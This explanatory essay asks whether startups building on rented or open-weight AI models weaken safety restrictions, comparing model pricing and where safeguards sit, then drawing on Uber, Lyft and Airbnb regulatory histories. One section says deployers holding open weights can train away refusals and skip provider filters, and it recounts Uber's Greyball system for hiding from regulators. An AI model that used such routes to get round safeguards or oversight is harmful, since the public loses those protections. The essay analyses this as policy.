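# Do startups built on rented AI models compete away safety restrictions?

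## Renting a model, and how competition could weaken its safeguards

A company can sell an AI product without training the model inside it. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Z.ai train large models that can converse, write and program, and let other companies build on them. A company that builds on a provider's model, called a deployer, might make a tutoring service, a coding assistant or a talking toy. It needs programmers and an idea, but not its own research laboratory or data centre.

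Cheap entry of this kind could weaken safeguards, which are any measures that limit what a model or product will do, such as refusals trained into the model, filters, checks on customers, or a rule that a person must approve an action. An established firm usually follows its market's rules and has a reputation to protect. A new entrant may not follow those rules and may have no reputation to lose. If users prefer the product with fewer limits, the established firm may decide that it has to loosen its own safeguards to compete.

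A market has a level field when rivals face the same effective obligations. Releasing the incumbent from obligations the entrant doesn't face levels the field down. Regulators can instead level it up by imposing the same obligations on the entrant, and so can gatekeepers, the firms an entrant cannot do without, such as a model provider, a cloud host or an app store. If nobody acts, the field can stay uneven for years.

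### Two ways to get a model

Renting is the simpler way. The deployer's software sends each user's message to the provider's servers and receives an answer, while the model stays with the provider. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable model available to the general public, at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received.

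The other way is to take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a leading example. A deployer can pay a host to run it. Cloudflare, an American cloud company, charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Or the deployer can rent machines and run the model on its own, which takes a lot of hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the GLM-5 line at roughly 744 billion parameters. The host Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* page lists the model in a format that uses one byte per parameter, so the parameters fill about 744 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, according to IntuitionLabs, so the parameters alone need six chips, and some clouds rent them only in servers of eight.

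Suppose a small product has 2,000 daily users who each send five messages a day. Each message uses 2,000 input tokens, including the product's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and gets a 400-token reply. Over thirty days, that makes 300,000 exchanges, with 600 million input tokens and 120 million output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so input and output cost $4,800 each, or $9,600 in total. The table shows the same calculation for other models, including the small GLM-5.3-Flash, which Doubleword runs.

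| Model | Access | Price per million tokens, in / out | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | rented | $8 / $40 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | rented | $4 / $20 | $4,800 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight, on Cloudflare | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1,368 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open-weight, on Doubleword | $0.15 / $0.50 | $150 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | rented | $0.10 / $0.50 | $120 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight, on a hired server | by the hour | about $20,000 to $36,000 |

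The last row uses prices from Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?*, which lists $3.49 an hour for each of Hyperbolic's own chips and $50.44 an hour for a server of eight from its rival CoreWeave. Hyperbolic rents out these chips, so it has an interest in the comparison. At those rates, a private server breaks even with Cloudflare's price only at fifteen to twenty-seven times this product's traffic, and only if one server can handle that much. The newest chips are not getting cheaper to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, though the listings behind the median changed over that time.

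Among the strongest models, the open-weight GLM costs about a seventh as much as Fable. Discounts for repeated text barely change this ratio. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens in each message are identical instructions that the server can cache, the Fable bill falls to about $6,090 and the GLM bill to about $855. Among the cheaper models, Haiku 5.5 costs less than the small GLM, so a startup with simple needs would not save money by leaving the rented models and whatever restrictions come with them.

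The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, however, which gives startups a reason to rent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the gap at about four months in September 2026. Fable 5.2 has come out since then, and Mozilla expects the gap to reset with every release. A startup that needs the best model has to rent it on the provider's terms, but one that can use a model a few months behind can choose an open one instead.

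### Where a safeguard can sit

What the deployer can strip out depends on where the safeguard is.

| Place | Examples | Can a deployer that rents remove it? | Can a deployer with the weights on a hired server remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | trained refusals, the provider's filters | No | Yes |
| The provider's terms and account checks | vetting, monitoring, closing an account | No, but it can change provider | Yes, though the server company has terms of its own |
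| The deployer's product | age checks, instructions to the model, human approval | Yes | Yes |
| The law | licences, bans, liability | No | No |

Fable 5.2 shows how much control a provider can keep over a model it rents out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes cybersecurity and biology filters that send many flagged questions to weaker models. In most applications, these cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and the biology questions to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work is affected can apply for looser settings, and Anthropic vets them first. By default, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for thirty days for safety monitoring. A deployer cannot turn off any of these measures itself, but it can switch to a provider with looser terms, so providers compete over safeguards as well as deployers.

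A provider that releases a model's weights has one chance to build in safeguards, before the release. According to LLM Reference, Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its own service and scheduled the release of the weights for after "safety hardening". Anyone who downloads the weights can train that hardening away, and the download doesn't include filters that ran on the provider's servers. A deployer that uses the model through a host such as Cloudflare is still bound by the host's terms, but the host has limited power over the deployer because other companies sell the same model.

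The remaining constraint is the law, but there is not yet much law on the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing their models' risks in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of them legal requirements. The law covers products more fully. A taxi service, a bank or a therapist must follow detailed, long-standing rules whether or not it uses an AI model.

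### The feared sequence

The worry has four steps, and each can fail.

1. A restriction costs the incumbent money or customers.
2. An entrant offers a comparable product without the restriction.
3. Users leave the incumbent for the entrant, and the restriction is why they leave.
4. The incumbent relaxes its own restriction to stop the losses.

The first step requires safeguards to have a real cost, and some cost very little. For the product with 300,000 exchanges a month, having Haiku 5.5 read every exchange and return a one-line verdict adds about $74 to a Fable bill of $9,600, or less than 1%. Human approval costs much more. If staff spend two minutes on one exchange in a hundred, they need 100 hours a month. Safeguards can also drive users away by refusing harmless requests, though the effect of these refusals can be small on average. Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of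 scientific research tasks and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted customers. Even with a small average effect, a virologist might get nothing useful all day, and such customers are the most likely to leave. Some buyers, perhaps schools or hospitals, would pay extra for restrictions, so the sequence would not start with them.

For the second step, the entrant must be able to drop the safeguard and expect to get away with it. Whether it can drop the safeguard depends on how it accesses the model. Its chance of getting away with it depends on the penalty, how quickly a regulator acts, and whether some gatekeeper refuses to do business with the entrant.

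The third step is the hardest to establish because entrants tend to differ from incumbents in several ways. A startup that picks an open-weight model to escape a provider's filters also cuts its bill by six-sevenths, so if it then attracts many users, the cause may be its price. Good evidence would be users who switch when prices are equal, or who leave just after an incumbent tightens a rule. They must also be users the incumbent would otherwise have had.

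In the last step, the incumbent relaxes a safeguard because of the entrant. It cannot do so where the law requires the safeguard, and timing alone is weak evidence that the entrant caused the change. Anthropic, for example, has reworked the biology safeguards on the earlier Fable 5, which it says substantially reduces false positives. A company might do that under competitive pressure or simply because its original filter was clumsy. Internal documents, public statements that name a rival, or a promise to match whatever competitors do would be stronger evidence.

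If the whole sequence runs, incumbents relax their restrictions and users of every product lose the protection. The sequence can also stop after the third step, with incumbents losing users but keeping their restrictions because the law requires them or because they value their reputation more than the lost sales. The safeguard then remains but protects a shrinking share of the public. The entrant may instead serve a separate market. Say an incumbent has 1,000 customers and an entrant signs up 300. If those 300 came from the incumbent, it has lost almost a third of its customers and has a strong reason to respond. If they are people the incumbent never served or always turned away, it still has its 1,000 and no new reason to relax its restrictions. The unrestricted product may still harm the 300, but the problem does not spread through competition. The entrant has 300 users in both cases,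 so its user count is weak evidence of whether competition is weakening safeguards.

### Businesses that plan on changing the law

An entrant can ignore a legal restriction for a while, but a business of any size needs a way to make its position last. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, named one way to do this. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a line of business knowing that the law is unclear or hostile, and makes changing that law a material part of its plan. Companies have always lobbied, mostly to protect what they already had, but the electric car maker Tesla set out to sell directly to buyers when many American states required manufacturers to go through independent dealers.

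The change need not be formal. Barry and Pollman (2016) say in a longer draft, circulated under the same title, that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule is worth as much to the company as repeal. Comparing rivals' obligations therefore means comparing the rules that officials enforce.

They describe three tactics. First, the company operates in a legal grey area, real or manufactured. A new business model helps because the company can argue that lawmakers never had it in mind, and whether the argument is correct matters less than how long it holds up. Second, the company puts growth ahead of profit, trying to become "too big to ban" before officials react. The fantasy sports sites DraftKings and FanDuel each spent more than $100 million on television advertising before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop taking entries in November 2015. Third, the company turns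 its users into a political force. DraftKings responded to the order by pointing to its half a million customers in the state, and FanDuel had recently gathered 145,000 petition signatures in two weeks. Uber, the ride-hailing company, used all three tactics. Companies also continue ordinary lobbying. Tesla, for example, was spending over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas alone.

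Barry and Pollman argue that several conditions favour the strategy. It helps if the business can add users quickly and cheaply, reach them often and directly, and appeal to both rich and poor, because laws change most readily when high earners want the change, and struggling workers make better advertisements for it. It also helps if the penalty is only a fine. In some states, moving money without a licence is a felony that carries prison, and payment startups have been noticeably more cautious there. State and local rules are easier to change than national ones, and politicians are easier to persuade than judges. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, had to fight federal copyright law in federal court, and both went bankrupt. Startups also have an advantage over established firms because they have no profitable business to endanger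 and their investors will tolerate years of losses.

These conditions come from famous cases and don't account for companies that tried the same strategy and failed. There are also exceptions. For example, the courier company Federal Express began lobbying in 1976 and won national deregulation of air cargo a year later, helped by a large competitor that changed sides. The list is a reasonable guide to where the strategy is worth trying, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of success.

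AI products fit Barry and Pollman's account in some ways but not others. A chatbot talks to its users every day, so the company behind it can reach them directly. But Barry and Pollman have in mind software for which one more user costs almost nothing, while a company that rents a model pays for every word. On the figures above, each daily user costs $4.80 a month with Fable 5.2 and six cents with Haiku 5.5, so growing at a loss is expensive with Fable and requires little sacrifice with Haiku. A deployer that drops a voluntary safeguard also has no law to change, so it can start looking for customers right away.

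A company that wins an exemption does not necessarily win it for its competitors either. New Jersey's law for Tesla allowed up to four dealerships and covered only makers of zero-emission cars that held a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Older manufacturers stayed under the dealer rules, and so would any later startup. If a new company can get an exemption that covers only itself, it then has good reason to stop asking for a broader one.

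Regulatory arbitrage is a different plan, though the two can look alike from outside. Barry and Pollman use the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's definition, in which a party changes the form of a deal but not its economic substance in order to fall under a more lenient rule. A firm that sells a restricted product under a label the statute does not mention needs the statute to stay as it is, so it does not want a public campaign. Regulators can redraft the definition, but the firm then looks for another gap. Incumbents can often copy the manoeuvre, and if they do, the restriction loses its force for everyone without any legislature voting to lift it.

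## Uber and Lyft: taxi rules rewritten for the newcomers

American cities regulated taxis long before Uber and its smaller rival Lyft let people book rides through an app. A typical large city capped the number of cabs, set their fares, checked drivers' criminal records and required commercial insurance.

The driver checks and the insurance protected people in and around the car. A passenger can't look up a stranger's record before getting in, and a pedestrian hit by a cab needs someone who can pay. The cap on the number of cabs mostly protected incumbents. Many cities required each cab to have a medallion, a resalable licence that the city issued in limited numbers, and owners gained from the shortage. Austin, Texas, allowed just over 900 cabs, and one company held most of the permits, according to R Street Institute's *Austin may move to deregulate taxis*, which argues for deregulation.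 Fare control protected both passengers and incumbents, since it stopped drivers from overcharging a stranded passenger and stopped competitors from undercutting the incumbents.

Some rules had no plausible safety purpose. Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* describes one in Miami-Dade County, Florida. Passengers who wanted a hired car other than a taxi had to book at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare of more than three times the hourly taxi rate.

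### Launching without permission

Uber began as UberCab, an app that found work for registered limousine drivers in their idle hours. Lyft and another startup, Sidecar, let people with no taxi or limousine licence carry passengers in their own cars. Kang reports that Uber first lobbied local governments to prosecute them. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". In 2012 Uber launched a similar service, UberX, and joined Lyft in arguing that the taxi rules didn't cover it. Uber thus dropped a restriction after seeing rivals operate without it, which is the last step of the feared sequence. However, Uber was itself a startup and owned no taxi medallions.

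Uber then grew from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014, often subsidising rides heavily. It told drivers to ignore official warnings and paid their fines. It also built a system called Greyball that identified government officials and hid Uber's cars from them in the app. In Miami-Dade it had more than 10,000 drivers while the county was still fining them and impounding their cars. When the county commission's chairman proposed a strict ride-hailing law in January 2016, Uber emailed its customers asking them to write to their commissioners, and the chairman withdrew the proposal within days. The county later legalised ride-hailing and evened out the rules by removing much of its regulation of hired vehicles, including taxis.

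### California's separate category

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) first sent Uber, Lyft and Sidecar orders to stop and $20,000 citations, then reached settlements that let them operate while it wrote new rules. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected Uber's argument that the commission had no authority over the company, and Lyft and Sidecar's claim that passengers' payments were voluntary.

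*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways a regulator can respond to a business that doesn't fit its rules: block it, exempt it, apply the old rules, or write new ones. Luxor Cab, a San Francisco taxi company, asked for the old rules to be applied, but California wrote new ones for a category it named the transportation network company. These companies use an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars.

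The new rules required each company to have a state permit and insurance of at least $1 million per incident. The company had to check every driver's criminal record, reject anyone convicted in the past seven years of offences such as drunk driving, violence or fraud, and review driving records every quarter. Each car had to pass a 19-point inspection every year. Drivers needed training, and only taxis could pick up passengers who hailed them in the street.

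But the rules did not cap the number of cars or set fares, and each company ran the checks on its own drivers. Commissioners said the rules would level the playing field with taxis, according to *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013). The rules did so only in part. The new companies had been defying the existing rules and now followed a lighter set, while taxis remained under city and county regulation.

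Other states soon followed, and by May 2017 at least 43 had passed ride-hailing laws, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017). The Texas bill it describes uses California's name for the category and has similar rules on intoxicated drivers and a similar ban on street pickups.

### Austin votes, and Texas overrules it

In December 2015 the Austin city council voted 9–2 to require fingerprinting for ride-hailing drivers, phased in over a year, as Batheja reported in the Texas Tribune. Fingerprints can link an applicant to a record under another name, which a search for the name the applicant gives might miss. Uber and Lyft said their existing checks were thorough enough and forced a public vote.

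Uber and Lyft gave about $9 million to the campaign to repeal Austin's fingerprint rule, roughly 85 times what their opponents spent, according to Fortune (2016). That came to more than $200 for each vote they won. They lost by 56% to 44% in May 2016, and both suspended service in the city. The Texas Tribune reported that startups that said they followed the rule then moved in. Kang cites surveys in which most residents said they had little trouble without the two companies.

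The companies could have operated under the rule. Houston and New York City already required fingerprints from ride-hailing drivers, according to a report quoted by the Institute for Justice (2016). Lyft had left Houston over the requirement, while Uber threatened to leave but was still operating there. The companies may have worried more about the precedent, since Atlanta, Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco were considering similar checks.

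After losing the vote in Austin, Uber and Lyft won in the Texas legislature. On 29 May 2017 the governor signed House Bill 100, which made ride-hailing a matter for the state alone and voided every city's rules on it, with exceptions for airports and cruise terminals. The law requires only name-based checks on drivers, according to KUT, Austin's public radio station. Companies must repeat the checks each year and turn away people on the national sex offender register. The law removed the stricter check that Austin's voters had chosen.

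The companies' exit and return also show that they took many riders from taxis. Austin's cabs provided 418,000 rides in October 2014, the year Uber and Lyft arrived, and 300,000 a year later, according to the Austin Monitor (2018). The figure was 563,000 in October 2016, when both companies were gone, and fell 76% to 137,000 in October 2017, when both were back. These figures don't show that anyone preferred a driver without fingerprint checks, because Uber and Lyft were usually cheaper than taxis and price alone could explain much of the switch.

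### London and New York push back

London regulated Uber under its existing minicab rules. The company held an ordinary minicab operator's licence from 2012, which Transport for London, the city's regulator, could refuse to renew. It did so in September 2017, citing how Uber reported serious crimes and how it had explained its software for evading officials. On appeal, a court granted Uber a 15-month licence in June 2018 after it changed its management and procedures. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its identity checks, and in September 2020 a court granted it an 18-month licence. Uber kept operating during both appeals, but the refusals led it to change its practices without any loosening of the minicab rules.

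When New York City threatened to limit Uber's growth, the company added a setting to its app showing the longer waits and higher prices it predicted. Kang counts New York among the places where lawmakers largely backed down. But in August 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year, exempting wheelchair-accessible vehicles. That December its taxi regulator set a pay floor for drivers on the largest apps, equal to $17.22 an hour after expenses. The freeze extended a version of the taxi cap to ride-hailing companies, and the pay floor was an obligation that taxi companies did not have. The apps were already large when New York imposed these rules, so their size did not protect them permanently.

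### What taxis lost, and what cities let them drop

The price of a medallion is a fair measure of what the cap on taxis was worth to the medallion's owner, because the buyer pays separately for the car, the driver and the insurance. Kang reports that the price fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016 in New York, and from $350,000 to less than $100,000 in Chicago over roughly the same period. Prices fell even though both cities still capped the number of taxis, because the caps no longer limited the number of cars competing with them.

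Some cities responded by loosening their taxi rules. In 2019 Houston cut the annual permit fee from $583 to $450 per vehicle and dropped most data reporting, according to Community Impact (2019). It also stopped requiring a specific, expensive model of card reader. The year before, 897 operators had failed to pay their permit fees.

Austin let taxi companies set their own fares from 2018, and some of them fought the change. A representative of Yellow Cab told the council that the companies were "adamantly opposed" and warned about the effect on elderly and disabled passengers. Council members worried about people who take taxis to medical appointments and can't wait for a cheaper hour. The city's transport director replied that ride-hailing companies were already undercutting taxis, so he did not expect prices to surge as much as people feared.

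In March 2022 the council also ended the franchise system, which had treated taxis as public utilities since 1950. The City of Austin said the change could cut application times from more than 30 days to one business day. Community Impact (2022) reported that the city had 220 cabs by then, down from 1,016 two years earlier. The pandemic accounts for some of that drop, so the ride counts from 2014 to 2017 are better evidence of how Uber and Lyft affected the taxi trade.

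### Deaths on the road

Ride-hailing could make roads more dangerous by adding traffic, or safer by giving drunk people another way home. Researchers have reported both results. Uber and Lyft reached different American cities at different times, so John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Livia Yi compared fatal crashes before and after each arrival. They found that crashes and deaths rose by about 3%. City Observatory reviewed a revised version of their paper in *Unsafe Uber?* and remained sceptical.

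The date Uber arrived in a city is a crude measure of its use there, because the city counts as having Uber from the first day whether it has fifty drivers or five thousand. For *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and Davis (2021) obtained Uber's monthly trip counts for census tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people. They matched the counts to federal records of fatal crashes and tested whether deaths fell more where Uber use grew more, allowing for fixed differences between tracts and for changes that affected all tracts at once.

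Eight new estimates using the older method, based on Uber's arrival dates, were a mix of positive and negative, and none was statistically significant. Arrival dates explained less than 3% of the variation in how much people used Uber. Estimates based on trip counts consistently showed that ride-hailing reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%. The effect was concentrated on nights and weekends, when drunk driving is most common.

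A later version of the study put the reduction in all traffic deaths at 5.4% in the areas where Uber operates, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). A still later version put it at 5.2%, or 627 lives in 2019, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Additional research shows Uber’s role in reducing drunk driving nationwide*. That is less than 2% of the roughly 34,000 road deaths a year in the study's national data, so the nationwide benefit is smaller than the headline percentage suggests.

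The trip counts make this stronger evidence than the studies based on arrival dates. However, Uber's staff decided what data to release, and the data left out New York and Seattle. Anderson and Davis received no payment for the work. Their method also assumes that nothing else was reducing deaths where and when Uber grew, an assumption they tested by comparing tracts within the same state.

Neither side of this dispute tested the rules that Uber and Lyft avoided. A drunk person who takes an Uber home is safer because someone sober is driving, whether or not that driver gave fingerprints. Injuries from vehicle collisions in Houston fell by 23.8% on Friday and Saturday nights after Uber arrived in 2014, according to the Colorado summary. Houston began requiring fingerprint checks that same year, so the benefit did not depend on dropping them. The crash studies also don't measure assaults by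 drivers, which criminal record checks are mainly meant to prevent.

### Whether the rules deserved to go

Benjamin Edelman and Damien Geradin, who study competition and regulation, called what companies like Uber do "spontaneous private deregulation". The Mercatus Center's *A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'* replied that this phrase reflects the incumbents' view, using the term "regulatory bricolage" instead to mean that the entrant repairs rules regulators had left broken. According to the reply, a New York taxi medallion once cost over $1 million, and studies rarely find that licensing improves quality as it is supposed to. The reply also says that passenger ratings bring a faster response to bad service than complaints about taxi drivers do.

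This argument is persuasive about caps and Miami-Dade's one-hour wait, but less so about driver checks and insurance. Passengers rate a driver after the ride, so ratings can't help the driver's first passenger, and pedestrians can't rate drivers at all.

Kang defends the same conduct on democratic grounds. If Uber had asked permission first, regulators might have refused before the public had tried the service. By launching anyway, Uber let people judge the service for themselves and forced officials to reconsider rules that few voters had noticed. Kang adds that the public can also say no. The scooter companies Bird and Lime copied Uber's tactics in Santa Monica, California, but scooters cluttered the pavements, public opinion was divided, and the city did not give way.

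Austin is a difficult case for this argument. Its residents had used Uber and Lyft for well over a year and heard an expensive campaign when they voted against the companies to keep the fingerprint rule. The state then overrode them. Supporters of the state law can reply that the legislature was elected too and that Texans outside Austin also had an interest in consistent rules, but the Austin vote was the most direct public judgment on the restriction. Greyball doesn't fit the argument either, because it kept officials from seeing how the service worked.

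### Where the rules ended up

Regulators mainly gave up limits on competition. Uber and Lyft escaped caps and fare control almost everywhere in the United States, although New York's later freeze was an important exception. Austin then gave its taxis the same freedom over fares. California's new category kept insurance, criminal record checks and vehicle inspections, which the entrants had to accept to become legal. Regulators therefore brought the entrants up to taxi standards on most safety rules and loosened economic rules for some taxis.

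The clearest safety loss was in fingerprinting in Texas, where taxis and ride-hailing companies remained under different rules. House Bill 100 applied only to ride-hailing companies, so taxi drivers were still subject to city checks. Austin and Houston also eased their taxi rules, but they focused on fares, fees, permits and paperwork rather than driver checks. Passengers lost the protection of fingerprinting mainly by switching from taxis, which still had to provide it, to services that didn't.

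## Airbnb: booking sites made to check for registration

Airbnb, a website where people rent rooms and homes to travellers, expanded in the same years as Uber and was just as willing to ignore local rules. New York and San Francisco eventually made Airbnb and its competitors check that hosts had registered with the city, and thousands of listings disappeared within weeks.

Hotels follow rules on the condition and cleanliness of their rooms, and their guests pay a tax on each stay. Separate housing laws limit the use of homes as hotels. Since the late 1960s, New York City has allowed stays of less than 30 days in a home only if a permanent occupant shares it with no more than two guests, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. San Francisco banned all short-term lets in the 1980s. A host who let an empty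 flat for a weekend broke these housing rules, and also avoided the hotel rules because the flat was a home.

The housing rules mainly protect people who are not part of the booking, such as tenants looking for a home. Host and guest both get what they want from an illegal stay, so neither has much reason to report it. New York's attorney general subpoenaed Airbnb's booking data and found that 72% of private short-term listings (25,532 of 35,354) had broken state or city law between 2010 and mid-2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbnb listings in New York are mostly illegal, AG says*.

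### Why fining hosts failed

San Francisco was lenient at first. Airbnb operated there for six years despite the ban, according to *Design Thinking* (2017), an article in a Georgetown law journal. A law that took effect in February 2015 then let permanent residents rent out their homes, for up to 90 nights a year if they were away. Hosts had to register with the city and carry at least $500,000 of liability insurance. Barry and Pollman count San Francisco among the cities where Airbnb succeeded in changing the law.

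Most hosts ignored the new law too. In March 2016, up to 5,399 of Airbnb's 7,046 hosts in the city, or 77%, had not applied to register, according to the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Short-Term Rentals 2016 Update* (2016). In the first year the city issued 79 violation notices and $680,000 in fines. That is about $126 per unregistered host, which many could have earned back in a night or two.

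The city couldn't do much better because it didn't know where the short-term rentals were. They were unmarked and Airbnb didn't disclose addresses or bookings, so about 92% of enforcement cases began with a complaint or a referral from another department. The law also set no penalty for websites that listed unregistered homes. Proposition F, a ballot measure in November 2015, would have required the sites to report their hosts' locations and bookings. Voters rejected it after Airbnb spent at least $8 million opposing it and sent hosts and guests door to door to campaign.

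New York had similar trouble. Its hosts faced fines but didn't have to register, as Skift reported, so the city had no list of legal hosts to compare with the listings. The attorney general got Airbnb's data only after a court fight over a subpoena, and Airbnb removed the hosts' names from it. The enforcement office estimated that by 2018 hosts were illegally using as many as 18,000 homes for short stays.

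### San Francisco makes the websites responsible

In 2016 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, its city council, made booking websites responsible for checking that homes were registered. Airbnb and its rival HomeAway sued. In response, the board dropped every restriction on publishing a listing and instead made it a crime to collect a fee for booking an unregistered home, with fines of up to $1,000 per booking. A federal judge rejected the companies' main arguments that November. Within a week, Airbnb's head of policy wrote in a local newspaper that the company was ready to cooperate.

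The San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017) describes the settlement that followed in May 2017. Hosts needed a registration number, or a pending application, to post a listing. The websites had to send the city a monthly list of their listings. When the city told them a registration was invalid, they had to remove the listing and cancel its future stays. Existing hosts had 240 days to comply.

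Airbnb had 8,700 short-term listings in December 2016 and about 4,140 after the January 2018 deadline, a drop of 52%, according to the city's figures in a newspaper report reposted by Tenants Together, a tenants' group. Airbnb removed 2,080 listings on the last evening. The smaller site FlipKey went from 555 listings to about 57, according to CBS News' *6,000 Short-Term Rentals Disappear From San Francisco Almost Overnight*. Applications to register rose from two a day to 88 on the day before the deadline. The city still had 2,170 approved hosts, barely more than in May, and was reviewing about 1,000 applications.

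*Design Thinking* argues that regulators made Airbnb combative by opening with subpoenas and bans, and that everyone would have done better if regulators had worked with the company from the start. This is plausible for New York, where Airbnb had offered to help set up a tax on stays before the subpoena. It fits San Francisco less well. The city left Airbnb alone for years and then legalised much of its business, but most hosts still didn't register until the websites risked fines.

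### Why courts allowed it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gave websites a strong defence against rules of this kind. It stops states and cities from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, so a city can't simply fine Airbnb for displaying an illegal listing.

Santa Monica, a small coastal city near Los Angeles, banned most short-term lets in 2015 and in 2017 barred websites from completing bookings for homes not on its register. Airbnb and HomeAway argued that to comply they would have to monitor users' listings and, in practice, delete the illegal ones, because users wouldn't want a site full of homes they couldn't book.

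In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen rejected both arguments, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The ordinance required the companies to check incoming booking requests, which are not public, against the city's register, but not to review any listing. Deleting listings that nobody could book would be the companies' own business decision. The court also rejected a free-speech claim because completing a booking is commercial conduct and expresses nothing. It repeated an earlier warning against giving online businesses "an unfair advantage over their real-world counterparts", which is close to the argument for a level playing field.

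The law professor Eric Goldman (2019), in *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*, noted that the outcome matched the San Francisco decision but called the opinion's language "overexpansive". The distinction between regulating bookings and banning posts makes little difference in practice. A website will usually take down a listing it can't earn a fee from, so a duty attached to bookings removes posts almost as reliably as a ban would.

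The distinction that made the rule lawful also left hosts somewhere else to advertise. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, could list the same illegal lets without breaking the ordinance because it doesn't process bookings. The court treated this as evidence that Santa Monica was regulating transactions and not speech.

### New York's Local Law 18

New York City's Local Law 18 takes the same form, though the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't cover New York. Hosts must register, and a website must verify the registration before it processes a booking. The city adopted the law in January 2022 and began enforcing it on 5 September 2023, according to the enforcement office's *Registration Law* page. A website faces a $1,500 fine for each illegal booking, according to Skift's *New York City Has Approved Only 257 Short-Term Rental Registrations* (2023). The law also bars hosts from registering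 rent-regulated flats, and building owners can have the city block short-term lets in their buildings.

Airbnb had little reason to make such checks voluntarily. The company put its New York revenue at around $85 million a year, and the city estimated that about 55% of it came from illegal listings. Airbnb would have lost that income, and any competitor that didn't check could have taken the bookings.

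Airbnb's short-term listings in New York City fell 86%, from 22,434 in August 2023 to 3,227 by 1 October, according to figures from the watchdog group Inside Airbnb in WIRED's *New York's Airbnb Ban Is Descending Into Pure Chaos*. Listings were still low a year after enforcement began, when the data firm AirDNA counted about 3,700 (Lung, 2024, *Airbnb asks NYC to roll back short-term rental law*). By September 2026 the city had more than 3,500 registered hosts.

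The city's own comparison is more dramatic but less reliable. The enforcement office's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18* compares an estimated 60,000 illegal listings in 2018 with 3,000 registrations in 2025. These figures count different things, since one home can have several listings on several websites.

New York's drop was larger than San Francisco's, probably because its underlying rule is stricter. San Francisco lets residents rent out a whole home while they are away, but New York requires them to be present and allows only two guests. Many San Francisco hosts could therefore become legal by registering, but a New Yorker with an empty flat to let could not.

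The website checks also made ordinary enforcement more practical. The office's director said that Local Law 18 had reduced illegal lets to a number "that can be handled with direct enforcement". In 2025 the city filed its first lawsuit under the law's new penalties, over ten flats in Manhattan. In the year to June 2026 it revoked 17 registrations because the hosts had made false statements.

### What hotels gained

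Local Law 18 made competition more equal by making Airbnb's hosts follow existing housing rules, without relaxing the rules for hotels. Hotels supported the law. They outspent Airbnb on lobbying by 20 to 1 in 2023, according to a study in the European Journal of Political Economy summarised in Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025). The council had passed the law before then, so that spending can't explain its passage, though it may have influenced the detailed rules. Hotels were also easier to organise. The city had 1,339 of them, most affiliated with national brands, according to the Washington Examiner's *How NYC hotels use regulations to block Airbnb competition*, an opinion piece on the same study.

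The study found that hotel prices rose by up to $19 a night and that the industry earned an extra $2.9 billion in 18 months. For price rises alone to produce that total, each of the 1,339 hotels would need to fill about 208 rooms every night at the full $19 increase, so the figure probably includes revenue from extra guests too. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Happens at Hotels When Laws Restrict Airbnbs?* reports that the hotels that raised prices were small and budget ones, the closest substitutes for a short-term let, so travellers on a budget paid part of the cost of the law.

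### Whether tenants benefited

The effect on rents is harder to establish. The New York City Comptroller's *The Impact of Airbnb on NYC Rents* compared listings and rents by neighbourhood and estimated that Airbnb had cost the city's renters an extra $616 million in 2016. Airbnb's *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* replies that more than 20 months into enforcement, Manhattan's median rent had passed $4,000 a month for the first time and vacancy rates had not changed. Neither argument is conclusive, because neighbourhoods that attract tourists may have rising rents for other reasons, and Airbnb's figures can't show what rents would have been without the law.

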